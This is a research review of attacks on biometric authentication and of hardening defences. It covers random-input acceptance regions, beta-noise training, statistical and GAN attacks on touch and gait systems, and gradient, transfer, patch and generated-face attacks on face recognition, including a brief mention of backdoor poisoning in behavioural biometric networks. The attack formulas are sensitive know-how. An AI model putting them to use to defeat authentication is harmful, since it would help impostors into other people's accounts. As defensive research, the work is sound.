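Training hardly constrains a classifier in regions without examples, because accepting or rejecting points there carries no penalty. Zhao and colleagues divided the range of one face feature into 100 equal slices and found that 24 of them contained practically no values from either the target user or the ten other people in the comparison. With hundreds of features, nearly all of the cube of possible feature values is empty in this sense.

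The amount of empty space a classifier accepts depends partly on how widely the samples vary. The classifier has to accept a larger area to include the user's samples when they are spread out, and it has to reject more of the space around the user when other people's samples are spread out.

Zhao and colleagues tested both effects on artificial data with 50 users and 50 features. First they kept the standard deviation of 49 users' features at 0.2 and raised the remaining user's from 0.05 to 0.35. That user's acceptance region grew until it filled nearly the whole cube, while the user's error rates rose only slightly. The averages over all 50 users barely changed, so a designer looking only at averages would have missed the growth.

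They then kept this user's spread fixed and varied the spread of everyone else's samples. The user's region was large when the other people's samples varied little, and it shrank as they varied more. Both effects appeared with all four classifiers, which supports the view that the training data are a major cause. The choice of classifier still mattered in the real data, where the random forest and the RBF SVM got very different results from the same face embeddings.

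### Why the forest's threshold behaves differently

Raising the threshold shrank the acceptance region much more reliably for random forests than for the other classifiers. In their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues show the random forest's region for faces falling from 78% to zero as the threshold rises. The linear support vector machine's region for faces hardly changes over most of the range.

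A forest's score is the share of its trees that vote for the user. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the trees disagree about random points because each was trained on different data and may place its boundaries differently in regions without data. Random points would then get a middling share of the votes and genuine samples a high share, so a stricter threshold can separate the two.

This could also explain why the forest did so badly on faces and so well on voices. If most random points get similar vote shares, a small difference in the threshold determines whether the forest accepts most of them or almost none.

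The score of a linear support vector machine keeps rising with distance from the boundary. A random input far from the boundary on the accepted side can therefore score higher than a genuine sample, so a stricter threshold may reject the user before it rejects the attacker. On the gait data, all the classifiers except the random forest still accepted a substantial share of random inputs at thresholds that rejected nearly every genuine sample.

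The forest's result is some evidence that requiring a minimum share of votes could have protected the forest in Garcia and colleagues' face login. The evidence is indirect because that system had to choose among 50 people.

### Hardening with beta-distributed noise

The defence fills some of the empty space with artificial impostor samples. For each user, Zhao and colleagues generated as many noise vectors as there were genuine samples and labelled them as belonging to someone else. The training data then consisted of equal parts user samples, other people's samples and noise.

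They drew the noise from beta distributions, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. For feature i, with μᵢ the average of the user's values, they set

αᵢ = |0.5 − μᵢ| + 0.5  and  βᵢ = 0.5

The noise value is a draw from this distribution if μᵢ is below 0.5, and 1 minus such a draw if μᵢ is above 0.5. The generator does this separately for each feature and combines the values into one noise vector.

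Suppose that a user's average on one feature is 0.2. Then

α = |0.5 − 0.2| + 0.5 = 0.8

A beta distribution with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5 has an average of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62. About 64% of its draws exceed 0.5 and about 28% exceed 0.9. Only about 14% fall between 0.1 and 0.3, near the user's average, compared with 20% for a uniform distribution. For a user whose average is 0.8, the distribution is reversed and most of the noise falls below 0.5.

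Noise sometimes resembles the user on a single feature, but hardly ever on all of them at once. If all 27 touch features behaved like the one in the example, the chance that a noise vector came within 0.1 of the user's average on every feature would be 0.14²⁷, or less than one in 10²². The classifier can therefore learn to reject the noise without rejecting many genuine samples.

The defence worked best for the random forest, whose average acceptance region fell to 0% on all four biometrics with no change in its false accept rate. The false accept rate stayed the same or fell in 13 of the 16 systems. It rose for the linear SVM on touch and face, and for the neural network on touch, where it went from 32.5% to 37.5%.

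Zhao and colleagues report in their introduction that 15 of 16 systems ended with an acceptance region below their false accept rate, but in their results section they report that all 16 did. Their table shows 14. The two exceptions are the linear support vector machines for face (acceptance region 11%, false accept rate 6.5%) and voice (6% and 3%).

They do not explain these exceptions. One possible reason is that the features of face and voice embeddings tend to average close to 0.5 after scaling. At μ = 0.5 the beta distribution is symmetric and puts most of its noise near 0 and 1, on both sides of the user's values. A flat boundary can't separate a cluster in the middle from noise all around it, but a random forest or an SVM with an RBF kernel can.

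An 11% acceptance region is still a serious weakness. If every user's region were this size, an attacker with five guesses would succeed with probability 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44%. With the 15% region before hardening, the probability would have been 56%.

A published value of zero does not prove that a system is safe. The values are rounded to two decimals, so a region of up to half a percent would appear as zero, and one guess in 200 might still succeed. The averages can also conceal vulnerable users, and the noise left two users of the voice forest exposed. Hardened systems therefore still need a limit on failed attempts.

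### Random swipes and random pictures

Most attackers can't submit features directly, so Zhao and colleagues also tried random raw inputs on the touch and face systems. For touch, they generated 100,000 random sequences of measurements in which each value depended on the previous ones, as in a real finger movement. For faces, they generated 100,000 images of random pixels. The usual software then turned these inputs into features. The table shows the share of these inputs each system accepted.

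| Raw input | Classifier | No hardening | Beta noise | Beta noise and raw random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | Linear SVM | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| Touch | RBF SVM | 40% | 36% | 1% |
| Touch | Random forest | 18% | 5% | 0% |
| Touch | Neural network | 32% | 26% | 0% |
| Face | Linear SVM | 12% | 14% | 0% |
| Face | RBF SVM | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| Face | Random forest | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Face | Neural network | 10% | 6% | 3% |

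For faces, the safer choice between the random forest and the RBF support vector machine depends on whether the attacker submits feature vectors or pictures. The forest accepted 78% of random feature vectors and 2% of random pictures, while the support vector machine accepted 1% of the vectors and 9% of the pictures.

A face network maps images of random pixel noise to similar embeddings, not random ones. Zhao and colleagues found that these embeddings occupied a volume of only about 5 × 10⁻³⁹⁰. If that volume lies inside a user's acceptance region, many random images succeed; otherwise nearly all fail, however large the region is.

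Beta noise gave little protection against these inputs because its vectors almost never fall in the small region of feature space that the inputs occupy. The random forest for touch was the exception. Zhao and colleagues therefore added features from raw random inputs to the training data as additional impostor examples, much as Garcia and colleagues did with their class of random images. This lowered every acceptance rate to 3% or less.

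This second defence is probably narrower than the first. The test inputs came from the same generator as those in the training data, and they all fell in the same tiny part of the cube. The researchers did not test other kinds of raw input, such as pictures of cartoon faces or striped patterns, which might produce embeddings elsewhere.

### Comparing distances instead

Zhao and colleagues also tested a comparison with a stored reference, which needs no trained classifier, on artificial data with 50 users and 50 features. They averaged each user's training samples into a template t and compared a new sample x with it by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

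s(x, t) = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

The acceptance region was close to zero, much smaller than those of the two support vector machines and the forest on the same data. A random guess has to resemble the template on many features at once, which becomes less likely with each added feature. For example, if a rule accepted only values within 0.1 of the template on each feature, a guess would pass with a probability of at most 0.2ⁿ for n features, or about one in ten million for ten features.

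The drawback was a higher equal error rate, which may matter less for modern face recognition because face networks learn embeddings in which distance separates people well. A small acceptance region also does not stop an attacker who searches systematically. Rahimi and colleagues' attack on stored embeddings worked against this kind of rule, but it started from real people's embeddings instead of uniform noise.

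Zhao and colleagues left open how well their attack would work against a one-class model, which learns only from the user's own samples. They expected the model's acceptance region to be small if it worked like a distance rule. In *Evaluating a Bimodal User Verification Robustness Against Synthetic Data Attacks* (2025), Gupta, Kumar and colleagues tested a one-class model that accepts a sample if the data around it are about as dense as the data around its nearest neighbours. They used face embeddings and the hand movements of picking up a phone from 86 people.

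Random samples got past the face model 20.93% of the time and never got past the pickup model. However, Gupta and colleagues drew these samples from the range of the victim's own training values, which the attacker in Zhao and colleagues' study does not know. The 20.93% therefore does not measure the acceptance region and can't be compared with the figures for the sixteen systems.

They also tested samples from generative adversarial networks. In these networks, a generator produces artificial samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other during training. The face model accepted 75.34% of the generated faces, while the pickup model accepted 2.44% of the generated movements. The face generator imitated pictures of the enrolled person, so this attack is closer to forging a known face than to guessing an unknown one.

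### Later tests on gait and touch

The beta-noise defence also worked when another team tested it. In *iCTGAN*, Mo and Kumar (2022) ran the same four classifiers on the original gait data and two further datasets, one with 55 people carrying phones in their pockets and one with 40 people wearing smartwatches. Without any defence, the average acceptance regions were 12%, 4.75% and 7.75%. Beta noise reduced them to 1%, 0.25% and 3.75%.

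Mo and Kumar proposed a different source of artificial impostors, a generative adversarial network trained on other people's walking data. This reduced the regions slightly further, to 0.75%, 0% and 2.5%. Error rates mostly stayed close to those of the unhardened systems, but the neural network's false accept and false reject rates on the watch data averaged 13.7%, much higher than for the other classifiers.

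Generated samples gave weaker protection on touch login. *GANTouch* (Agrawal, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) studied continuous authentication, in which a phone keeps checking its user during normal use. The study compared a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network and boosted trees on swipes from 117 people, with each decision based on five consecutive swipes.

For each user, they trained two generative networks, one to imitate that person's swipes and one to imitate other people's, and added the output of both to the training data. Unlike beta noise, this method also gives the classifier extra examples of swipes it should accept. The experiment does not show how much each network contributed.

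Agrawal and colleagues tried three attacks on every classifier. The first used other people's unmodified swipes. The second sent uniform random vectors, as Zhao and colleagues had done. The third, the population attack, used the average μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each feature in three other swipe datasets:

xᵢ = μᵢ + r · σᵢ

Here r is a random number drawn separately for each feature from a normal distribution, written N(0, 3). The spread is wide, so many of these vectors lie well outside the range of ordinary swipes, and the population attack also partly tests regions of feature space that contain no real swipes.

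Before hardening, the classifiers accepted 7% to 12% of other people's swipes, 9% to 27% of the random vectors and 24% to 34% of the population vectors. After hardening with the generated samples, they accepted 4% to 23% of the random vectors and 9% to 20% of the population vectors. False reject rates for genuine users stayed about the same, between 2.9% and 4.5%.

The paper's abstract reports average increases of 27.5% and 21.5% in the false accept rate of the unhardened systems under the two attacks. These figures fit the reported ranges only as average false accept rates under attack. They are too large to be increases, because a rise from at least 7% to at most 34% can't exceed 27 percentage points.

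The hardened support vector machine resisted the attacks best on average, closely followed by the random forest. Boosted trees did very well against ordinary impostors but poorly under the other two attacks. The random forest and boosted trees offered quite different levels of protection despite training on the same kind of data, so a claim about decision trees as a family may not hold for both.

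In Zhao and colleagues' test, no touch classifier accepted more than 3% of random vectors after training with beta noise. The datasets and thresholds differ, but the gap suggests that, on touch data, imitating real swipes is less effective than beta noise at making classifiers reject empty regions of feature space. Agrawal and colleagues did not test beta noise, and Mo and Kumar's gait results slightly favor the opposite conclusion.

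### Guesses based on other people's behaviour

An attacker with recordings of other people can make much better guesses. *Revisiting the Security of Biometric Authentication Systems Against Statistical Attacks* (Habib, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that looks for behaviour many people share. The attack sorts other people's samples into clusters, draws a box around each person's samples within each cluster, and finds where the boxes overlap. Its first guess is the centre of the overlap in the most promising cluster. If that fails, it tries the other clusters' centres and then individual samples from the overlaps.

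The researchers tested the attack on touch data from 99 people, using half of them to prepare it and the other half as victims. The first guess succeeded against 43% of users protected by an RBF support vector machine and 36% of those protected by a neural network. Within five guesses, these figures rose to 92% and 91%. A simpler attack that started with the population average succeeded on the first guess against 33% of users protected by the support vector machine.

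The choice of classifier made little difference for touch biometrics. Habib and colleagues calculated that the average share of users compromised over the course of the attack was 95% for the support vector machine and the neural network, 94% for nearest neighbours and 93% for the random forest. These classifiers were already weak, since they judged single swipes and had equal error rates of 22% to 29%.

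The voice results show more clearly why it is risky to rely on the acceptance region alone. Like Zhao and colleagues, Habib and colleagues trained an RBF machine on recordings from the same set of 118 celebrities. In Zhao and colleagues' test, this type of classifier accepted almost no random vectors. When Habib and colleagues used guesses based on other people's voices, they got into 9% of the accounts at the first attempt and 52% within ten.

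Habib and colleagues did not test their attacks on hardened classifiers. Beta noise seems unlikely to stop these attacks, because it teaches a classifier to reject points far from the user's samples, while the attacks aim at regions where real people's samples overlap. Their own defence compares two consecutive rejected samples. A genuine user who is rejected usually tries again with a similar sample, whereas the attacker moves to a different part of the feature space. The defence detected the two strongest attacks 94% of the time on average and mistook 3% of genuine users' samples for attacks, but it can't help when the attacker's first guess succeeds.

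More recent work on touchscreen behaviour has also studied poisoned training data. In *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems* (2026), Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in the training data of two kinds of neural network, which then accepted between 25% and 48% of the poisoned sequences. No one seems to have repeated the 2020 comparison for random inputs to face and voice classifiers.

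## Deep face recognition before and after adversarial training

The attackers described so far mostly had to guess, using random pixels, random vectors or other people's behaviour. An attacker with a copy of the face network can calculate how to change each pixel so that the embedding moves in the desired direction. This nearly always works against an ordinary network, and the changes can be too small to notice. Adversarial training forces the attacker to make much larger changes, but the best-known face networks trained this way also became far worse at recognising people.

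Most current face systems have no separately trained classifier at the end. They compare two embeddings and accept if these are close enough. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a large benchmark of face networks under attack, write this rule as

D(x, r) = ‖f(x) − f(r)‖², accept if D(x, r) < δ

Here f is the network, x the new picture, r the reference picture and δ the threshold. The network scales every embedding to length 1, so D depends only on the angle θ between the two embeddings and equals 2 − 2 cos θ.

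### A small change in two dimensions

Suppose a toy network maps a picture of 10,000 pixels to a point on a circle of radius 1. Changing any one pixel from black to white rotates this point by 0.01 radians (about half a degree), clockwise for some pixels and anticlockwise for others. The reference embedding is (1, 0). The threshold is δ = 1.445, which one of the networks in RobFR uses and which corresponds to an angle of 74°.

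A stranger's picture produces the embedding (0, 1), at 90° to the reference. The distance is D = 1² + 1² = 2, so the system refuses. The attacker then changes every pixel by 2 of its 255 brightness levels, always in the direction that rotates the point towards the reference. One pixel contributes only 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.00008 radians, but 10,000 of them add up to 0.78 radians, or 45°. The new embedding is about (0.71, 0.71), and

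D ≈ (0.71 − 1)² + 0.71² ≈ 0.59

The system now accepts the stranger. If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the contributions would have cancelled out, and the point would typically have moved by about half a degree. A network can therefore handle camera noise well and still fail against noise of the same strength that an attacker has computed.

Dodging instead moves an embedding away from the reference. A genuine picture whose embedding is at 40° to the reference has D ≈ 0.47. Rotating the embedding 45° further away raises D to about 1.83, so the system rejects the right person.

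### Three gradient attacks

Researchers first designed the standard gradient attacks for image classifiers. Yang and colleagues rewrote them to act on the distance between embeddings. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. For dodging it computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ D(x, r))

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel, so every pixel changes by ε. For impersonation, r is a picture of the victim, and the plus sign becomes a minus sign.

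In a real network the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ D(xₜ, r)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. Yang and colleagues used the closely related basic iterative method because the two performed about equally well. They took 20 steps of size 1.5ε/20.

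The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit ε. It looks for the smallest change that succeeds:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(δ − D(x′, r), 0)

The first term penalises large changes, and the second penalises failure, dropping to zero once the distance reaches the threshold. The constant c balances the two, and the attacker finds a good value by repeated trials. For impersonation, D and δ swap places in the second term.

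All three attacks manipulate the embedding f(x′), which the service's final classifier h then uses to make the decision h(f(x′)). If f(x′) lies very close to the victim's own embeddings, h receives almost the same numbers as it would from the victim. A support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network would then all tend to accept, and the forest's lack of a gradient would not protect it. This applies to the three classifiers that Garcia and colleagues placed on FaceNet, even with their extra classes for noise and fake faces. The final classifier has more influence on dodging, because an attack that only pushes an embedding away does not determine where it ends up.

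### Fifteen ordinary networks

Yang and colleagues tested 15 ordinary networks, including FaceNet, ArcFace and several small ones suited to phones, on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of photographs. The test uses 3,000 pairs of pictures of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. Each network judged between 98.2% and 99.7% of the unaltered pairs correctly.

For each pair, the researchers searched for the smallest ε at which a white-box attack succeeded. With the basic iterative method, the median ε was between 1.06 and 1.78 brightness levels for dodging and between 0.77 and 1.41 for impersonation, depending on the network. A change of two levels out of 255 was therefore enough to defeat every network on at least half of the pairs.

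The choice among these networks made little practical difference, since the most resistant one withstood less than twice as much change as the weakest. Yang and colleagues found that the architecture mattered more than the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises), and that larger networks tended to be more robust. The loss functions behind the recent gains in accuracy did not substantially improve robustness.

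In their white-box figures, impersonation is easier than dodging for every network except FaceNet, although they conclude that it is harder. The threshold may explain this result. Embeddings of two strangers tend to be roughly at right angles, so an impersonator has to reduce the angle by only about 16° to reach a threshold near 74°. A stricter threshold would make impersonation harder and dodging easier.

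### Attacks made on a different network

Attackers without a copy of the target network can compute the change on a substitute and hope that it also fools the target. Yang and colleagues used each of the 15 networks in turn as the substitute, with ε = 8. Images transferred best between networks with similar architectures or loss functions, and the small networks were easy to fool.

Part of the difficulty is that face networks rely on different regions of the face. The researchers' own attack therefore blanks out four small squares around landmarks such as the eyes and nose, choosing new positions at every step to keep the change from depending too heavily on one region. Using images made on four public networks, the attack had success rates of 76.7% for dodging and 65.0% for impersonation against Microsoft's commercial service. Tencent's service resisted better, but the researchers still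 did not consider it reliable. Both results are for the services as they were around 2020.

In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing different parts of the system. They used projected gradient descent with ε = 8 to attack five networks that each recognised 100 people. The table shows how often dodging succeeded.

| Target network | Attacker knows nothing | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
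|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40% | 51% | 93% | 94% |
| FaceNet | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 87% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 87% | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing a network's architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing its training data. The difference is large for VGGFace, but for the 50-layer ArcFace network, knowing the training data helps more. For four of the five networks, an attacker who knew neither still succeeded more than 80% of the time, so keeping both secret would have protected those networks poorly.

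### Training on manipulated pictures

Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the training. Yang and colleagues write the objective as

min over ω, W of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖ηᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + ηᵢ), yᵢ, W)

The network f has weights ω, and W is a matrix with one row for each person in the training set. Picture xᵢ shows person yᵢ, and the loss L is high when the network and W assign the picture to the wrong person. Training alternates between an inner maximisation and an outer minimisation. The maximisation finds the change ηᵢ that increases the loss most while altering no pixel by more than ε, and the minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures.

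The researchers used nine attack steps with ε = 8. They also tried TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean pictures against stability under attack, and three defences that only alter the picture before the network processes it. The table gives the median size of the smallest successful change, in brightness levels. The first two columns of changes are for the basic iterative method and give the largest change to any pixel. The last column is for the Carlini-Wagner attack and gives the root-mean-square change across the picture.

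| Defence | Accuracy on clean pairs | Dodging | Impersonation | Dodging, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (15 networks) | 98.2–99.7% | 1.06–1.78 | 0.77–1.41 | 0.54–0.85 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 |
| Rounding to fewer brightness levels | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
| PGD training | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 |
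| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 |
| PGD training, CosFace loss | 86.2% | 9.83 | 10.02 | 1.96 |
| PGD training, ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 |

JPEG compression appears to help against the iterative attack, but the Carlini-Wagner attack defeats it with changes no larger than those required to fool an unprotected network. As with decision trees, the failure of one gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness.

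The iterative attack needed a change about six to thirteen times as large to fool the adversarially trained networks as to fool the ordinary ones. At the ε used in training, the attack would have failed on more than half of the pairs. The improvement against the Carlini-Wagner attack was only about two- to fourfold, so the protection was strongest against the kind of change used in training.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

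The 91.3% accuracy understates the damage because it comes from the threshold that maximizes accuracy on a test with equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs. A login system needs a much lower false accept rate than that threshold gives.

In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) tested four hardened networks from the RobFR library at two thresholds, one set for a false accept rate of 0.1% and the other for the highest accuracy.

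| Hardened network | Genuine pairs accepted at 0.1% false accepts | False accepts at the most accurate threshold | Genuine pairs accepted there |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace loss | 38.88% | 7.23% | 84.23% |
| PGD, CosFace loss | 28.47% | 9.67% | 84.03% |
| TRADES, ArcFace loss | 12.84% | 16.63% | 59.53% |
| TRADES, CosFace loss | 51.90% | 8.67% | 88.46% |

At a 0.1% false accept rate, even the best of these networks would reject 48% of genuine login attempts, and the worst would reject 87%. The figures are consistent with those of Yang and colleagues. For the network with PGD training and the ArcFace loss, the last two columns imply an accuracy of (84.23% + 92.77%)/2 = 88.5%, close to the 87.7% in the benchmark.

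A network that rejects this many genuine users also easily rejects attackers. The median changes in the benchmark come from the lenient threshold, so we can't use them to judge how robust a usable system would be.

Training on weaker attacks reduces accuracy less. *FaceGuard* (2020) compares a FaceNet trained in the usual way with one trained on single-step attacks. Accuracy on LFW fell only from 99.13% to 98.27%, although this doubled the number of errors. In recent work, training on multi-step attacks still reduces accuracy by several percentage points. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) compares identification networks trained with and without ten-step attacks, at an ε of about 8 levels. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 93.3% on one set of celebrity pictures and from 91.2% to 83.4% on another.

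### Many people and few pictures of each

Face recognition makes the min-max objective unusually hard to optimize. The matrix W grows with the number of people in the training set. *Partial FC* (2020) describes a way to train on 10 million identities. At that scale, with embeddings of 512 numbers, W would contain 5.12 billion weights, or about 20 gigabytes at four bytes each. Adversarial training with nine attack steps also computes the loss and its gradient ten times for each batch of pictures, compared with once in ordinary training.

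Partial FC reduces computation by comparing each picture with the right person and only a sample of the others. This may work less well in adversarial training, because the inner maximisation searches for the wrong person the network is most likely to confuse with the right one, and that person may not be in the sample.

Having few pictures of each person causes a different problem. The network must learn to ignore large differences in pose, lighting and age, yet still separate people who look alike. Adversarial training also requires it to correctly identify every image within ε of each training picture, which probably prevents it from using many of the fine details that distinguish similar faces. A handful of pictures may not be enough for it to learn which of the remaining details are reliable.

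The people who later use the system are usually not in the training set. Robustness therefore has to carry over to the faces of new people, but the objective only rewards correct answers about the people in W.

The size of the training set alone does not explain the loss of accuracy in RobFR. Yang and colleagues trained their hardened networks on CASIA-WebFace, which contains pictures of about 10,600 people. The ordinary FaceNet in *FaceGuard* was trained on the same dataset and reached 99.13% accuracy.

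### Printed glasses, masks and patches

An attacker in front of a camera can't adjust every pixel of the image but can wear something. In *Accessorize to a crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer dodge recognition or impersonate someone else. They worked mainly with white-box access. In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif and colleagues trained a generative network to produce glasses for the same two purposes.

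Such attacks change x to x + Mη, where M is 1 for the pixels that the object covers and 0 elsewhere. The changes inside this area can be as large as the attacker likes, because people expect a pair of glasses to be visible.

Tong and colleagues added simulated glasses, stickers and face masks to digital pictures. The glasses prevented correct identification in 98% to 100% of cases when the attacker knew the whole system, but in only 3% to 23% when the attacker knew nothing about it. These tests did not include printing the glasses or photographing someone wearing them, so real glasses would probably succeed less often. The masks were harder to stop. A single mask pattern used on 20 different faces still succeeded in 56% to 91% of cases, which would let an attacker produce masks in bulk.

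The researchers then hardened the five networks by training them on pictures with a manipulated rectangle over part of the face. After this training, VGGFace resisted more than 70% of the attacks with glasses and stickers but remained very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, the success rate of masks fell from 100% to 24%, while glasses and stickers still succeeded much more often. Mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against the other four hardened networks. Training against one object therefore did not reliably protect against another, and the results varied by network.

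*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports a test with ten people wearing a printed patch. ArcFace, the network used to design the patch, failed to recognise them in 63.4% of video frames indoors and 65.5% outdoors. FaceNet failed in 92.0% indoors and 96.0% outdoors, although the patch was not designed for it. FaceNet may be easier to disrupt, and some of the failures may have occurred because the patch covered part of the face.

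Researchers have since tried 3D-printed masks and patterns of light projected onto the face. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that recent physical attacks often require special equipment or a separate calculation for each wearer. These requirements limit casual use but would not stop a determined attacker with a single target.

### Hardening against edited faces

More recent attacks edit the face itself, for example by making it look slightly older or turning the head. A limit on the change to each pixel does not describe such edits well, because a small turn of the head alters many pixels a lot.

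Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, developed both an attack of this kind and a defence. They represent the picture by a latent code l, from which a generator G can rebuild it. The attack looks for a change η to the code that minimises

sim(f(G(l + η)), f(r)), with ‖η‖ ≤ β

Here "sim" is the cosine similarity between the edited face and another picture of the same person, and β limits the strength of the edit. The attacker aims to dodge recognition and must be able to submit a digital file. Shapira and colleagues tested seven ordinary networks, which at the highest strength, β = 3, still recognised on average about 46% of the people in LFW and 37% in a second dataset.

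The defence fine-tunes an existing network on edited faces. It does not need the matrix W, because it works with three pictures at a time: an edited picture a, another picture p of the same person, and the picture n in the batch that most resembles a but shows someone else. The loss is

max(sim(n, a) − sim(p, a) + μ, 0)

The loss reaches zero once a is more similar to p than to n by at least the margin μ. The method therefore needs only two pictures of each person. To save time, the researchers used only three attack steps during training, compared with 30 in the tests. They also mixed in clean pictures, to preserve accuracy, and pictures with small pixel changes. Training each network took about four days on eight graphics processors, after roughly nine processor-days of preparation.

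The table shows how many genuine LFW pairs each of two networks accepted before and after adversarial training. The training did not include DiffPrivate, a stronger but much slower attack by other researchers.

| Test | ResNet before | ResNet after | RepVGG before | RepVGG after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Their attack, β = 2 | 70.8% | 84.3% | 69.4% | 84.7% |
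| Their attack, β = 3 | 39.5% | 50.7% | 40.5% | 54.3% |
| DiffPrivate, strength 4 | 71.8% | 86.6% | 72.7% | 92.6% |
| DiffPrivate, strength 6 | 33.8% | 47.2% | 38.0% | 50.0% |

The results at lower strengths are a better guide because, at the highest strengths, people also found it much harder to tell whether the edited face was still the same person. A network's failure to match the faces may therefore sometimes be reasonable. The gains were smaller on the second dataset, where ResNet improved from 59.6% to 65.4% with β = 2 and hardly at all with β = 3.

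Accuracy on clean pictures did not fall, unlike in RobFR. But the threshold allowed 1% false accepts, ten times the rate in Kim and colleagues' retest, and the LFW test had only 216 pairs, so the rise from 99.1% to 99.5% represents a single pair. The result shows that adversarial training need not ruin a face network, but not that the network would stay accurate at a strict login threshold.

### New faces and commercial services

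The strongest attacks on commercial services now generate a new face, whereas earlier ones started from a picture of the attacker. Kim and colleagues generate a face that looks nothing like the victim but matches the victim's embedding. For example, the attacker can choose to generate a man's face that the system accepts as a particular woman.

The method uses 100 base faces with the desired attribute. The attacker has the service compare a photograph of the victim with each of them and converts the resulting confidence scores into a list of similarities s. The attacker also needs the similarities R between the base faces themselves, but has to collect these only once. If the rows of A are the base faces' embeddings in the attacker's own network, the new embedding is

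v = AᵀR⁻¹s, scaled to length 1

Another network turns v into a picture. The method works because combinations of even a limited set of faces come fairly close to any target. For k base faces and embeddings of d numbers, the expected squared cosine similarity between a random target and its closest match in their span is k/d. With k = 100 and d = 512, the similarity is about √(100/512) ≈ 0.44, above the threshold of about 0.34 that many face networks use to accept a match.

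With the better of two picture generators, on two of the test datasets, Amazon's service accepted between 86% and 94% of the generated faces at the default threshold of 80 out of 100. At the stricter police threshold of 99, it accepted between 5% and 14%, though the figure reached 41% on a third dataset. The same group's 2026 attack, described earlier, did far better at the threshold of 99.

Visible resemblance plays little part in these decisions. Paik and colleagues found the same on Amazon's service. The pictures they had built to match as many people as possible all looked like white men, yet they matched women and people of other ethnic groups.

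Kim and colleagues also tried their method on dating apps. They made fake profile pictures from their own selfies, then passed the live face check as themselves. Bumble, Badoo and Tinder gave the profiles verification badges, although the people pictured did not exist.

The hardened networks varied in how well they resisted these generated faces. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, the four adversarially trained networks from RobFR accepted none of the faces when the attacker used confidence scores. They accepted up to 12.2% when the attacker ignored the scores and relied only on the attacker's own network, so using the scores had made the attack less effective. Another network had a mathematical guarantee that small pixel changes could not alter its decision. It accepted 84% of genuine pairs, far more than the adversarially trained networks, but also between 76% and 91% of the generated faces.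 The guarantee did not cover these faces because the attacker had generated them rather than slightly changing an existing picture.

A network that places pictures of the same person closer together can use a stricter threshold. Kim and colleagues trained a prototype of this kind. Its threshold was about 0.3, while comparable networks used about 0.2. It matched between 2.5% and 15.5% of the generated faces to the victim, compared with at least 96% for two ordinary networks. The stricter threshold can't fully explain the difference, since 0.3 is below the expected similarity of 0.44. The prototype may also arrange faces differently from the attacker's own network. If so, an attacker who trained a similar network might regain much of the lost success.

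## Handwritten signatures and two kinds of support vector machine

If an attacker can move a face embedding close to the victim's, the classifier that receives it is unlikely to reject it. The classifier's role is easier to examine with handwritten signatures, because Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019), in *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, attacked the same signatures through linear and RBF support vector machines, each with two kinds of features. One of the four combinations accepted none of the manipulated forgeries but rejected all of the manipulated genuine signatures, and both results probably have the same cause.

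### The systems and their ordinary errors

The systems classify a scanned image of the signature, without any record of how the pen moved. Each image has 150 × 220 pixels, and software sets the background pixels to zero. For each user, Hafemann and colleagues trained one support vector machine on five of that user's signatures and five from each of the other users.

Half of the systems used a handcrafted description of texture called CLBP (completed local binary patterns). It compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, turns the result into a code and counts how often each code occurs, which gives 200 numbers per image. The other half used SigNet, a neural network that had learned its features from the signatures of 531 other people.

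The table gives the equal error rates before any attack. The impostor samples are skilled forgeries, in which someone has imitated the user's signature.

| Dataset | People | CLBP, linear | CLBP, RBF | SigNet, linear | SigNet, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCYT-75 | 75 | 26.5% | 27.0% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| CEDAR | 55 | 28.0% | 21.4% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| GPDS-160 | 160 | 26.7% | 24.6% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
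| Brazilian PUC-PR | 60 | 26.8% | 19.6% | 6.8% | 5.2% |

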